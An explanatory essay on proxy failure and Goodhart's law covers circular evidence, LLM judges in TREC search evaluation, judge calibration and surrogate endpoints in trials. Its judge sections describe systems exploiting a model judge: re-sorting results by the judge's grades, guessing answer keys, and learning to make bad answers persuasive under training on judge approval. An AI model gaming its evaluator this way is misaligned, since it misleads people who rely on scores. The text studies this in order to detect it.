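A weak proxy's history matters for deciding what to do about it. Suppose one proxy's correlation with the goal has always been 0.3, while another's started at 0.7 and fell to 0.3 under optimisation pressure. Easing the pressure might restore the second to 0.7, but there is no reason to expect it to improve the first. For a decision that depends only on today's correlation, the two proxies are equally good.

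A more difficult objection is that a single case can fit both descriptions. John and colleagues originally used the term *proxy failure* only for proxies that optimisation makes worse. They argued that pressure towards failure arises when rewards or selection depend on the proxy and there are ways to raise it that bypass the goal. In a commentary printed with the article, Jakob Kapeller and three co-authors replied that many proxies fail without such feedback. Their example was profit as a measure of how well scientific publishers perform. Publishers make margins of 20 to 40 percent, which the commentators attribute to indirect subsidies, monopoly rents and researchers who write and review articles without payment. High profits in this industry were a misleading sign of good performance from the start. John and colleagues accepted the point and introduced the terms *open* and *closed failure*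 in response.

Another commentary, *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science* (2024), by Higgins, Gillett and colleagues, shows how hard it can be to distinguish an unverified proxy from one that optimisation has spoiled. Its main example is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, a 36-item test that psychologists use to measure social ability. Researchers almost always combine the answers into a single score and often compare scores between populations. But several studies suggest that the items don't measure one thing, and the way they group together can differ even between ethnic and linguistic groups in the same country. In a meta-analysis, half of the estimates of how consistently the items measure the same thing fell below the usual standard.

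Higgins and colleagues blame what they call *proxy pruning* for psychological tests that pass as valid on incomplete evidence. Good evidence for a test comes from several sources, including a theory of what the test is supposed to measure. Researchers drop the evidence that is hard to produce and interpret, and keep the simple statistics.

John and colleagues think this case can count as either kind of failure, depending on the goal. The test was a poor proxy from the start if the goal is to understand social ability. If the goal is instead to publish valid measures, competition to publish made matters worse by rewarding simple scores over good evidence.

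It helps to separate the test from the process of checking it. Competition for publication can explain why nobody checked the test in a new population, but that doesn't mean competition broke a relationship that used to hold there. If the competition eased tomorrow, the scores would be no more valid in that population than they are today. To spoil the test itself, competition would have to make a working test worse, for example by leading researchers to keep shortening it until it stopped working.

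Causal Goodhart does cover the heart-rhythm trial. It includes what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, in which someone changes the proxy directly without affecting the goal. The drugs acted on extra heartbeats in much this way, so the case was both a causal Goodhart effect and an unverified substitution.

The two descriptions are compatible. Causal Goodhart explains why the correlation was no use once doctors started prescribing the drugs. "Unverified substitution" describes the evidence doctors had beforehand, and would have been just as accurate if the drugs had saved lives. A regulator can therefore identify it from the evidence before any patient takes the drug. Causal Goodhart also requires an intervention that changes the proxy. The health-cost case lacks one, because the hospital used predicted costs to choose among patients and didn't change what they cost.

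### When optimising a proxy does harm

Recent theory gives more precise conditions for when optimisation is harmless and when it is not. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy. They represent optimisation as keeping only the cases above some threshold on the proxy and then raising the threshold without limit. There are four possible outcomes:

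- *No Goodhart effect:* the proxy stays correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum.
- *Benign:* the correlation fades to zero among the remaining cases, but the goal still approaches its maximum.
- *Weak:* the average on the goal stays below some ceiling short of its maximum.
- *Strong:* the goal is driven to its minimum.

The benign outcome is the one in the table of selected cases above, where the correlation shrank among the top scorers while their average on the goal kept rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that it holds for normal distributions when the goal varies more than the discrepancy, even if the two are related. If *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the discrepancy and *c* their covariance, then at a high threshold *m* the average on the goal is approximately

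*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

*a* + *c* is the covariance between the goal and the proxy. If it is zero, optimising the proxy does not improve the goal, and if it is negative, optimisation makes the goal steadily worse. If the goal varies more than the discrepancy, *a* + *c* must be positive. For an unverified proxy, nobody knows whether this condition holds.

Harm becomes more likely when the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution. This could easily happen with watch time, because most people watch for an hour or two while a few leave a television on all day. Selecting the highest watch times then mostly selects these few subscribers, who may be no more loyal than average. If the errors are unrelated to the goal and the goal itself has no heavy tail, this selection produces the weak outcome. A cap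 on daily minutes, like the one in the streaming service's formula, is a partial defence.

The strong outcome can occur if large errors go with low values of the goal, as they would if people who leave the television running have lost interest and are about to cancel. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which the average value of the goal falls towards its minimum, zero, as the threshold rises. Surprisingly, a thinner tail of errors makes it fall faster. Doubling a high threshold cuts the average to about a quarter if errors of twice the size are a quarter as common, and to about a sixteenth if they are a sixteenth as common.

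Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest studying the tails of real proxies to see where the danger is. That would help, but a heavy tail in the proxy might come from the goal, which would be good, or from the discrepancy, which would be bad. Only measurements of the goal can show which it is, and Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge that in practice people observe neither the goal nor the discrepancy.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that without a mathematical description of the gap between proxy and goal, nobody can say in advance where optimisation will begin to do harm. They therefore want a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. Their case for caution is reasonable, but not knowing the gap doesn't establish their further claim that the strong outcome is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation. It is also compatible with the benign outcome,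 and Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong one depends on a particular link between the errors and the goal.

Neth uses a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. In this model, the value of a situation depends on several features, the proxy includes only some of them, and resources are limited. Maximising the proxy then drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources spent on those features could have gone towards the proxy.

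Whether maximising an incomplete proxy is harmful depends on the starting point. In Neth's example, the features are happiness and beauty, the true value is their sum, and the proxy counts only happiness. The best achievable total is about 6.64, with equal amounts of each. Maximising happiness alone leaves no beauty and a total of about 4.25. The same optimisation of the same proxy therefore lowers the total from 6 in a world that starts with 3 of each, but raises it slightly from 4 in a world that starts with 2 of each.

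Neth turns this into two conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if the best achievable situation includes more than the minimum of at least one feature that the proxy ignores. Maximising the proxy will then miss the best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds if we already have more than the minimum of some ignored feature, and dropping to that minimum would leave us worse off than now, whatever we gained elsewhere. Maximising the proxy will then eventually make things worse than doing nothing. Both conditions concern the long run, and Neth notes that we can't infer from them how soon the harm will arrive.

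In the model's example, optimising the true value instead of happiness alone would gain about 2.4 units, so it is worth doing if that gain outweighs the effort of finding and measuring the true value. But calculating the gain requires already knowing the true value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy has the same problem. They propose to keep changing the proxy so that it covers the features that currently matter most and least, which requires measuring how much each feature contributes to the goal.

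Neth also considers a more modest remedy, which is to optimise the proxy, stop if the goal starts to suffer, and look for a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether the goal is going up or down, not an exact measurement. A city that rewards hospitals for shorter waiting times may hear from patients within weeks if care gets worse. But the streaming service won't know whether its new subscribers stayed for a year until the year is over, and by then its engineers may have retuned the ranking fifty times.

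## How to find circular evidence for a proxy

A streaming service may have plenty of apparent evidence that watch time tracks retention without ever having compared the two. Subscribers who watch more may have higher engagement scores only because the score includes watch time. A forecasting model may rate them as loyal only because it was trained on watch time. Several trade articles may all repeat one executive's opinion that viewing drives renewals. In that case, the service would have the same evidence even if watch time had nothing to do with retention.

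Evidence for a proxy is *circular* when it depends on the proxy or shares its errors. You can find it by asking whether each result would have come out the same way if the proxy and the goal were unrelated.

### Criteria that contain the proxy

In the crudest form of circular evidence, people redefine the goal as the proxy. Police officers use a field sobriety test, with tasks such as walking in a straight line, to decide whether someone is impaired. Three foundational studies tried to validate how officers recognise people under the influence of drugs. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* reports that all three also used the field sobriety test as the reference standard for impairment, and that none considered how often unimpaired people fail it. A sober person who failed because of poor balance would therefore count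 as a correct detection.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from search engines. If researchers declared the ten documents that a search formula ranks highest to be the relevant ones, the formula would get ten out of ten. You can recognize this form of circular evidence because nobody can describe a case that does well on the proxy and badly on the goal.

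More often, the proxy is only part of the criterion. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion *incorporation bias*. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of how well X-rays and CT scans detect faults in a shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The study counted a shunt as faulty if doctors decided to operate on it, but doctors look at the scans before they decide.

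Even a worthless test can look informative this way. Suppose a clinic diagnoses an illness when a patient has at least two of three signs. Half of its patients are ill. Two of the signs are genuine, and each appears independently in 80 percent of ill patients and 10 percent of healthy ones. The third sign is a coin flip landing heads. A researcher who checks the coin against the clinic's diagnoses will find heads for 64 percent of the patients diagnosed as ill and tails for 61 percent of the others. Both figures would be 50 percent if the researcher checked the coin against which patients are actually ill.

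Removing the proxy from the criterion can introduce a different bias. Karch and colleagues (2016) simulated tests for Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. Doctors diagnose living patients using combined criteria that include a protein called 14-3-3. An autopsy gives a more certain diagnosis, but only a small fraction of patients have one, and those patients may not be typical. The simulation compared three standards for judging the protein: autopsy alone, the combined criteria alone, and autopsy where available with the combined criteria for everyone else.

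Autopsy alone gave the best estimate of the protein's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it identifies), while the combined criteria made sensitivity look too high. The mixed standard did better for specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the test clears), reducing the bias to between 0 and 10 percent. No standard was best for both measures, even though one was free of incorporation bias.

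Incorporation is common, and it can work against the test that researchers are promoting. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* examined 18 studies of procalcitonin, a blood marker for serious infection in newborns. In 10 of them, the reference standard included a competing test, such as C-reactive protein. This would make the competing test look better than it is and could hide a real advantage of procalcitonin.

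It is less clear how much this circularity matters. *Bias in the physical examination of patients with lumbar radiculopathy* cites a systematic review that found no significant effect of incorporation bias. But an average across many studies can hide a large effect in those where the diagnosis depends heavily on the test. The coin in the example counts for a third of the diagnosis, and it would gain much less from the circularity if it were one of ten signs. Pooling more studies with the same flaw doesn't fix the problem. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation*, a review of a method from traditional Chinese medicine, concludes that no adjustment in a meta-analysis can restore the missing independence.

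Personnel psychologists use the related term *criterion contamination* for influences on a measure of job performance that have nothing to do with performance. Suppose a company checks its entrance test against managers' ratings of the people it hired, and the managers have seen the test scores. If true performance and test scores are unrelated and equally variable, and each rating equals true performance plus half the test score, the test will correlate with the ratings at 0.45. The company can prevent this by keeping the scores from the managers, but that won't be enough if it has already given its best sales territories to the highest scorers, who will then sell more whether or not the test measures ability.

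An evaluator can find either problem by checking how the criterion was produced. The proxy may be part of the criterion's formula, may have been visible to the raters, or may have influenced an earlier decision that affected the outcome.

### Criteria that share the proxy's errors

A criterion can leave the proxy out and still go wrong in the same cases. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of Point-of-Care CXCL13 Measurements for Lyme Neuroborreliosis* tests a marker in spinal fluid for Lyme disease of the nervous system. The diagnostic criteria leave out the marker but include the fluid's white blood cell count and an antibody measurement, both of which are biologically associated with it. If something other than Lyme disease raised all three, the marker would appear to have detected Lyme disease correctly.

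A little algebra shows how misleading a shared error can be. Let *G* be the goal, *Z* something irrelevant and *U* an error, all independent with variance 1. Suppose

proxy = *Z* + *U* and criterion = *G* + *U*.

The proxy and the criterion each have a variance of 2, and their covariance is the variance of *U*, which is 1, so their correlation is 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5. The proxy and the goal have nothing in common, so their correlation is 0. If all the variables are normally distributed, the top 1 percent on the proxy will average 1.33 standard deviations above the mean on the criterion and exactly the mean on the goal.

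Suppose instead that the proxy is *G* + *U* and the criterion is *G* + *V*, where *V* is a separate error of the same size. The proxy and the criterion again correlate at 0.5, but this proxy correlates with the goal at 0.71. If the variables are normally distributed, no amount of data on the proxy and the criterion alone can distinguish the good proxy from the worthless one.

A third measure, *G* + *W*, can distinguish them if its error, *W*, is unrelated to the errors in the other two. The worthless proxy correlates with it at 0, and the good one at 0.5. But the data can't establish that *W* is unrelated to the other errors, so someone has to argue for that from how each measure works. For example, two well-being questionnaires filled in by the same employees on the same afternoon will probably both pick up that day's mood and a wish to please the employer. Sick leave records also have errors,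 but different ones. Warning signs of a shared error include using the same data source, rater, instrument or occasion.

### Search systems tuned on their own judge

When developers tune a system on the evaluator that later scores it, the two can have the same errors. This is now a practical problem for search engines because language models do much of the grading.

TREC is a long-running series of search evaluations. Research teams submit systems that rank passages of text for a set of queries, and human assessors grade how relevant the passages are. The organisers then score each system from 0 to 1 using NDCG, which is higher when the most relevant passages are ranked first. In 2024 one TREC competition also used UMBRELA, a tool that grades passages with a large language model.

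Upadhyay and colleagues compared the two sets of grades and concluded that UMBRELA could replace human assessors. Their main evidence was a Kendall's tau of 0.89 across 75 systems. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of systems that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so 1 means complete agreement.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, object that weak systems inflate this figure, because any method can tell them apart from good ones. Among the 20 best systems by human grading, tau was only 0.51, so the two methods disagreed about the order of 24 percent of pairs. They also point out that grading passages for relevance is the same task as ranking them by relevance, so anyone can turn the judge into a search system.

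Clarke's team had done roughly that in the competition. They gathered the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary searches, had the language model GPT-4o grade them, and then had a language model compare the best ones in pairs. The resulting system ranked fifth when graded by UMBRELA and 28th when graded by human assessors.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everyone used the judge. They re-sorted every submitted system's results by UMBRELA's grades and scored the new rankings twice, once with those same grades and once with the human grades.

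| Systems compared (best by human grading) | Tau between UMBRELA and humans, original systems | Tau after re-sorting by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

Re-sorting consistently improved the systems' scores from human assessors, so UMBRELA's grades contain useful information about relevance. But twelve of the re-sorted systems scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA, while humans gave the same twelve only 0.68 to 0.72. The high scores are nearly automatic because UMBRELA's grades determined both the order and the scores.

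The falling tau is harder to interpret. Re-sorting makes the systems more alike, and human assessors had graded only 27 queries, so a second group of humans might also have ordered the leading systems differently. The tau of −0.40 comes from ten pairs of systems, seven of which UMBRELA put in the opposite order from the human assessors. This is weak evidence that UMBRELA ranks worse systems above better ones. There is better reason to think that it could no longer identify the best of the good systems, which a judge must do to test a claim of beating the state of the art.

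Dietz also worked on the 2025 paper, in which she and her colleagues describe the experiment again and include it in a list of recurring faults in evaluation by language models. They add that researchers usually validate a judge on existing systems. Most of the original TREC entries were built without such a judge, so the TREC result supports using UMBRELA on systems of that kind, but not on later systems that have one built in.

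Developers can cause this problem unintentionally by building a system with a model closely related to the judge, or by training it on data that a similar model labelled. The sign to look for is any model, prompt or set of labels in the system's development history that also appears in the evaluation.

### How well the usual safeguards work

A common precaution is to use a judge from a different model family, because language models tend to give higher scores to text from their own family. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one family for evaluation, or having several models vote and excluding any related to the system under test. They warn that the bias may persist even then, because different companies train their models on much of the same text.

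*DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that using a different model family can help. The researchers used a language model to write answer keys for long reports, each listing facts that a good report should contain. They tested the keys against a system designed to exploit this kind of evaluation. The evaluation held up when the keys were based on source documents and written by a model from a different family. Because the two conditions were combined, this doesn't show how much a different family would help alone.

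In the same work, system rankings from the automatic keys had a tau of 0.734 with rankings from human-written keys and 0.505 with rankings from fully human judgements. One possible reason for the gap is that a language model matched reports to facts on both sides of the first comparison, so its mistakes would have counted as agreement.

Agreement between two judges can mislead for the same reason. Suppose each judge correctly classifies 80 percent of answers as good or bad. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68 percent of answers and are right about 94 percent of those. If they make identical mistakes, they agree on every answer but are right on only 80 percent. An evaluator who sees only the verdicts would probably trust the second pair more. The evaluator can check for shared mistakes by having people grade a sample without seeing either verdict, then counting how often both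 judges are wrong. Both would be wrong on about 4 percent of answers if their mistakes were independent, and on about 20 percent if their mistakes were identical.

Human grades are a better safeguard, provided the graders don't see a language model's verdict before they grade. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw the model's verdict first tended to go along with it, even when it was demonstrably wrong. To catch this, they suggest planting false verdicts and checking whether the graders notice.

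A human-written answer key protects less than it seems to, because a system may be able to predict it. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a system that had guessed the key perfectly and knew the judge's instructions. It scored 0.97 to 0.99, though they don't believe its reports were nearly perfect. In a later TREC evaluation, automatic scores for whether citations supported the text were also between 0.97 and 0.99 for several versions of their system. Human graders in a separate part of TREC gave different versions scores from 0.59 to 0.80. The comparison is indirect because the two parts set different tasks, but the automatic scores barely distinguished the versions.

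Some measures need no judge because the right answers are already known. Canva, a design software company, tested its search engine by having a language model invent documents, along with queries a user might type to find one of them again. Knowing the right answer to each query removes the judge's errors, but finding an invented document is still only a proxy for helping real users. Canva therefore followed these tests with experiments on real users. Its search engine also contained no language model that could have exploited the tests.

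*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same risk in training. Feedback becomes more prone to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence. Models and evaluators may then adapt to each other while performance on independent criteria stagnates or falls.

### Can a model judge be calibrated?

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that when one language model's verdict supports another's claim, the support is "circular by construction", and that neither a better judge nor calibration can fix this.

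Romanchuk and Bondar make a conceptual argument and run no experiment. They say that a claim has support only if valid rules of inference connect it to observations. A database query or a sensor reading can supply an observation, while a language model only produces another claim. They assume that the software of a typical AI agent treats statements from the agent and from its tools as the same kind of thing, accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation, and lets statements from language models affect which claims it accepts. If one of the tools is a language model, the software can treat a claim as confirmed without anyone having observed anything. They limit the theorem to software that doesn't distinguish between observing and generating, and they propose adding that distinction.

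This is a good description of an unchecked judge, but a model judge can be checked the way a thermometer is. People trust a thermometer because someone has compared its readings with a better standard and recorded the errors, rather than because of how it works inside. Romanchuk and Bondar's own definition seems to allow this kind of check, since they accept that new observations strengthen the support for a claim, and human grades of a sample of answers are new observations. They might object that their definition rules out random generation as a valid step, but laboratory tests also have random errors, and doctors rely on them because the error rates are known.

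Suppose a judge approves 90 percent of the answers that human graders consider good and 30 percent of those they consider bad. If it approves 60 percent of a new batch, the estimated share of good answers is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 50 percent. The judge is poor, but the estimate is sound as long as its error rates are the same for the new batch.

That condition can fail if developers now train the system on the judge's approval. Unlike the weather measured by a thermometer, the system can adapt to the measurement. Suppose it learns to make bad answers more persuasive without producing any more good ones. The judge now approves 60 percent of the bad answers, so its overall approval rises to 75 percent. The old correction then gives an estimate of 75 percent good answers, when the true figure is still 50 percent.

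Calibration also holds only for a particular use. *NormasTCU* (2026) compared a model judge with human grades on searches in Brazilian Portuguese and found that the judge was too generous. The judge was still adequate for ranking search systems on two measures that account for where relevant results appear, but not on the share of the top ten results that were relevant or the share of all relevant documents that reached the top ten. Dietz and colleagues cite another case where automatic measures ranked whole systems in exactly the same order as humans did, while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61.

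A calibrated judge's verdict is evidence only because of the human grades used to calibrate it, and only for systems and uses like those the humans graded. Developers who tune a system on the judge need new blind human grades of the tuned system's output. Using a larger model in place of the human graders can help in studying optimisation, but it calibrates the judge only to that model.

### Tracing the evidence to its origin

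Citations can make one piece of evidence look like several, or make an opinion look like evidence. For example, a report may cite an article that cites a conference talk in which the speaker asserted, without data, that watch time drives retention. One sign of this problem is a growing number of sources with no new data sets.

Careful researchers can give readers this impression too. Dietz and colleagues (2025) say their findings corroborate those of Clarke and Dietz. But both papers re-sort the same TREC systems with the same grades, and they share two authors, so the second paper is not an independent confirmation of the first.

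The following procedure catches this problem along with the other forms of circular evidence.

1. List every finding that anyone offers in support of the proxy. Follow each citation back until it reaches data or an assertion, and merge findings that come from the same data.
2. Write down what each finding depends on: the ingredients of the criterion, the data source, what the raters could see, and any models or labels that also went into the system.
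3. Delete every finding that depends on the proxy or shares its errors. If the proxy is only one ingredient of the criterion, try recalculating the criterion without it before deleting the finding.
4. Check what the remaining findings support: correlation, effect prediction or stability under optimisation.

Here is how the streaming service's evidence might look after this exercise.

| Finding | What it depends on | Decision |
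|---|---|---|
| Heavy viewers have higher engagement scores | Watch time makes up 40 percent of the score | Delete |
| Account managers rate heavy viewers as more loyal | The managers could see viewing histories | Delete |
| Heavy viewers are active on more days | The same player logs, which count a television left running | Delete |
| A forecasting model predicts that the new ranking will raise retention | The model learned to treat watch time as a sign of loyalty | Delete |
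| Three trade articles say that viewing drives renewals | One conference talk with no data | Delete |
| Among last year's new subscribers, 68 percent of heavy viewers renewed, against 55 percent of light viewers | Billing records | Keep |
| In an experiment with 10,000 people in each group, the new ranking changed retention by +0.3 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.1 to +1.7 | Random assignment and billing records | Keep |

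The seven findings reduce to two. The billing records show only a correlation, and the experiment tests the ranking itself but is too small to show whether the ranking raises retention.

The deleted findings don't count against watch time, but the service has almost no evidence yet about the decision it wants to make.

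## Testing a proxy when the goal can sometimes be measured

The streaming service can't wait a year to judge every ranking change, but it can use past experiments that recorded both watch time and retention to decide how far to trust watch time in the next one. If only one such experiment exists, an analyst can ask whether the extra viewing accounts for the gain in retention. A much better test is to compare many experiments and check whether the changes that added the most viewing also added the most retention.

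### Adjusting for the proxy in one experiment

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test in 1989. Statisticians usually summarise it as four conditions:

1. The treatment changes the proxy.
2. The treatment changes the goal.
3. The proxy predicts the goal.
4. Among people with the same value of the proxy, those who had the treatment do no better or worse on the goal than those who didn't.

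The fourth condition is the most demanding, because it requires the treatment's whole effect to pass through the proxy. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) writes it as *Y* ⊥ *W* | *S*, *X*, meaning that the goal *Y* is independent of the treatment *W*, given the proxy *S* and background characteristics *X*. The heart-rhythm drugs in CAST did not meet this condition, because they killed patients whose extra heartbeats they had suppressed.

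An analyst can't prove the fourth condition by finding no remaining effect, because a small trial may simply be unable to detect one. In 1992 Laurence Freedman and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with a fraction:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect after adjusting for the proxy) / (total effect).

If a treatment improves the goal by 10 points, and the effect falls to 4 points after adjusting for the proxy, the proportion explained is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6.

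*Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues, 2026) describes this measure as highly unstable. Suppose the estimates of both effects in the example have a standard error of 4 and a correlation of 0.8. The total effect is then statistically significant, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the proportion runs from about 0.13 to 2.35, and a proportion above 1 makes no sense.

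A larger trial would narrow the interval, but adjustment can mislead even when the estimates are exact, which is a worse problem that a larger trial wouldn't fix. Suppose a new ranking raises a loyalty score by 10 points because it helps people find better shows. It also adds 6 minutes of viewing a day, but the extra viewing has no effect on loyalty. The service doesn't record how much spare time people have, but each unit of spare time adds one minute of viewing and one point of loyalty.

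Suppose two subscribers watch the same amount, one with the new ranking and one with the old. The new ranking added 6 minutes to the first subscriber's viewing, so she must have 6 fewer units of spare time, which lowers her loyalty by 6 points. Her loyalty is therefore only 4 points higher than the other subscriber's, rather than 10. The proportion explained is 0.6, although none of the ranking's effect on loyalty passed through viewing.

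The proportion explained can also be 0.6 when the whole effect passes through viewing time. Suppose the new ranking adds 10 minutes of viewing and each minute adds a point of loyalty, for a total effect of 10 points. Among people who watch equally much, each unit of spare time lowers loyalty by 0.4 points, perhaps because it leaves room for a rival service. A subscriber with the new ranking has 10 units less spare time than one who watches equally much without it, so her loyalty is 4 points higher. Viewing time therefore appears to explain only 6 of the 10 points.

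Random assignment gives the two groups the same spare time on average, but comparing people with equal viewing removes that balance. Analysts can adjust only for what they have recorded, as with heart damage in CAST. Kallus and Mao (2020) write in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* that strong conditions of this kind "almost always fail in practice".

### Comparing effects across experiments

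In 2000 Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues proposed pooling many trials instead. Their method separates two kinds of association:

- *Individual-level association:* within a treatment group, patients who do better on the proxy also do better on the goal.
- *Effect-level association:* trials in which the treatment has a larger effect on the proxy also show a larger effect on the goal. Medical researchers call this trial-level association.

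Only effect-level association bears directly on whether to adopt a treatment because it improved the proxy. To estimate it, the analyst first works out two numbers for each trial *i*: the treatment's effect on the proxy, *α*ᵢ, and its effect on the goal, *β*ᵢ. The analyst then estimates how the true effects vary from trial to trial. If *V*(*α*) and *V*(*β*) are their variances and *C*(*α*, *β*) is their covariance,

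*R*² = *C*(*α*, *β*)² / (*V*(*α*) × *V*(*β*)).

An *R*² of 1 means that the effect on the proxy predicts the effect on the goal exactly, and an *R*² of 0 means that it doesn't help in a straight-line prediction. Spare time can't bias the result, because every *α* and *β* comes from comparing randomly assigned groups. The method assumes that the next treatment resembles those in the pool.

The *surrogate threshold effect* is the smallest effect on the proxy for which the 95 percent prediction interval for the effect on the goal lies wholly above zero. Decision-makers can use it to judge whether a gain on the proxy is large enough, which they can't do with *R*².

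Suppose that across the streaming service's past experiments, each extra minute of viewing goes with 0.05 points of retention, and that individual experiments scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A change that adds *x* minutes has a predicted gain of 0.05*x*, and the interval's lower end is 0.05*x* − 1.96 × 0.3. That is above zero only if *x* exceeds about 11.8 minutes. (The calculation treats the line and *x* as known exactly, so the real threshold would be higher.)

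Few changes may clear the threshold even when *R*² looks good. If the effects of ranking changes on viewing average zero with a standard deviation of 6 minutes, *R*² in this example is 0.5, and only about 1 change in 40 clears the threshold. Halving the scatter raises *R*² to 0.8 and lowers the threshold to 5.9 minutes, but five out of six changes still fall short.

### Minimal residual disease in myeloma

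Multiple myeloma is a blood cancer. Treatments have improved so much that trials take longer and longer to show a difference in survival, so researchers want an earlier measure. One candidate is *minimal residual disease* (MRD), the cancer cells that remain after treatment. A patient typically counts as MRD-negative if a test finds fewer than one cancer cell in 100,000.

In April 2024 two research teams, one from the University of Miami and one called i2TEAMM, presented separate meta-analyses to an FDA advisory committee. Both used a version of Buyse and Molenberghs's method. The FDA now accepts MRD as a basis for accelerated approval in myeloma. It has published no threshold for how strong the statistical evidence must be, so i2TEAMM had to choose its own:

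- *Fully validated:* at least one of two estimates of *R*² is above 0.8 and neither is below 0.7, with a lower confidence limit above 0.6. The individual-level odds ratio must also be above 3, with a lower limit above 1.
- *Reasonably likely:* the estimates of *R*² meet a slightly looser standard, or the odds ratio is above 3 and statistically significant, whatever the value of *R*².

Ge and colleagues applied the method to 11 myeloma trials, reconstructing patients' data from published survival curves. The goal they measured was survival without the cancer getting worse, which is itself a proxy for overall survival. The individual-level odds ratio was 4.37 (interval 3.78 to 4.96). *R*² was 0.68 (interval 0.28 to 0.89), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.82, with a plausible range of 0.53 to 0.94. Under the German institute IQWiG's rule, the surrogate would be neither proven nor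 disproven.

On these figures, MRD misses i2TEAMM's standard for *R*² and qualifies as "reasonably likely" only because of its individual-level association. Cardiologists had the same type of evidence for extra heartbeats. The case for MRD is stronger, since an *R*² of 0.68 is some evidence that treatment effects correspond, but 11 trials aren't enough to determine how closely. Most of the treatments had similar effects, so the points on the graph bunch together and the slope is hard to estimate.

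Ge and colleagues also simulated sets of trials with known true associations to see how often i2TEAMM's rules would accept a surrogate.

| True *R*² | Accepted as fully validated | Accepted as reasonably likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3–6% | 99–100% |
| 0.65 | 23–26% | 97–100% |
| 0.95 | 49–75% | 97–100% |

The ranges cover true odds ratios of 1, 3 and 7. Even with a true odds ratio of 1, meaning no individual-level association, almost every surrogate met the rules for "reasonably likely". The estimated odds ratios were far too high, averaging 5.6 when the true value was 1. One possible reason is that patients who live longer have more time to become MRD-negative.

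These simulations deserve some caution because, averaged over all settings, the estimates of *R*² got worse when the simulated trials had 1,000 patients instead of 300. More data should improve the estimates, so the simulation or the estimation method may be flawed. The high acceptance rates are still a good reason not to accept a surrogate based on individual-level association alone.

### The surrogate index

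A company launching its first long experiment has no past trials to pool. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang designed the *surrogate index* for this situation. It combines several short-term measurements into a prediction of the goal.

The streaming service would start with last year's subscribers, whose retention it already knows, and fit a model that predicts retention from first-week viewing, searches, logins and background characteristics. It would then run a short experiment, apply the model to everyone in it, and compare the average predictions:

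estimated effect = average of *h*(*S*, *X*) in the treatment group − average of *h*(*S*, *X*) in the control group,

where *h*(*S*, *X*) is the expected value of the goal for people with short-term measurements *S* and background *X*.

*The long-term effect of childhood exposure to technology using surrogates* (2022) lists the four assumptions. A randomised experiment satisfies the first two, which are that people of every kind could end up in either group (*overlap*) and that no hidden factor affects both who gets the treatment and the outcome (*unconfoundedness*). The third, *surrogacy*, is Prentice's fourth condition applied to the whole set of measurements. The fourth, *comparability*, requires the measurements to predict the goal in the same way in the old data as in the experiment.

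Using many measurements makes surrogacy more plausible, because a change that affects retention without affecting viewing may still affect searches. But the model's estimate of how much viewing increases retention may still include retention caused by spare time.

Athey and colleagues tested their index on a California job-training programme called Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN). In the late 1980s researchers randomly assigned welfare recipients in six counties to the programme or a control group, and later records covered their outcomes for nine years. *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning for Dynamic Treatment Effects and General Nested Functionals* (2022), whose setup follows Athey's data, uses earnings and welfare payments in the first six quarters to predict average earnings over 36 quarters. Athey's team found that the index could recover the long-term effect much sooner than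 direct measurement, and with less sampling variation.

This was a real test because the long-term answer came from a randomised experiment. But it covers only one programme, and the prediction used six of the 36 quarters in the average it was predicting, so a sixth of the goal was known in advance.

The result also depends on how the analyst builds the index. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) reanalysed GAIN with ridge regression, which shrinks the weights on noisy measurements. The estimate moved closer to the true effect as the index included more kinds of measurement and as the data increased from 16 quarters to 32. Estimates from ordinary regression didn't improve with more measurements. Waiting for data from beyond the sixteenth quarter also reduces the time the method saves.

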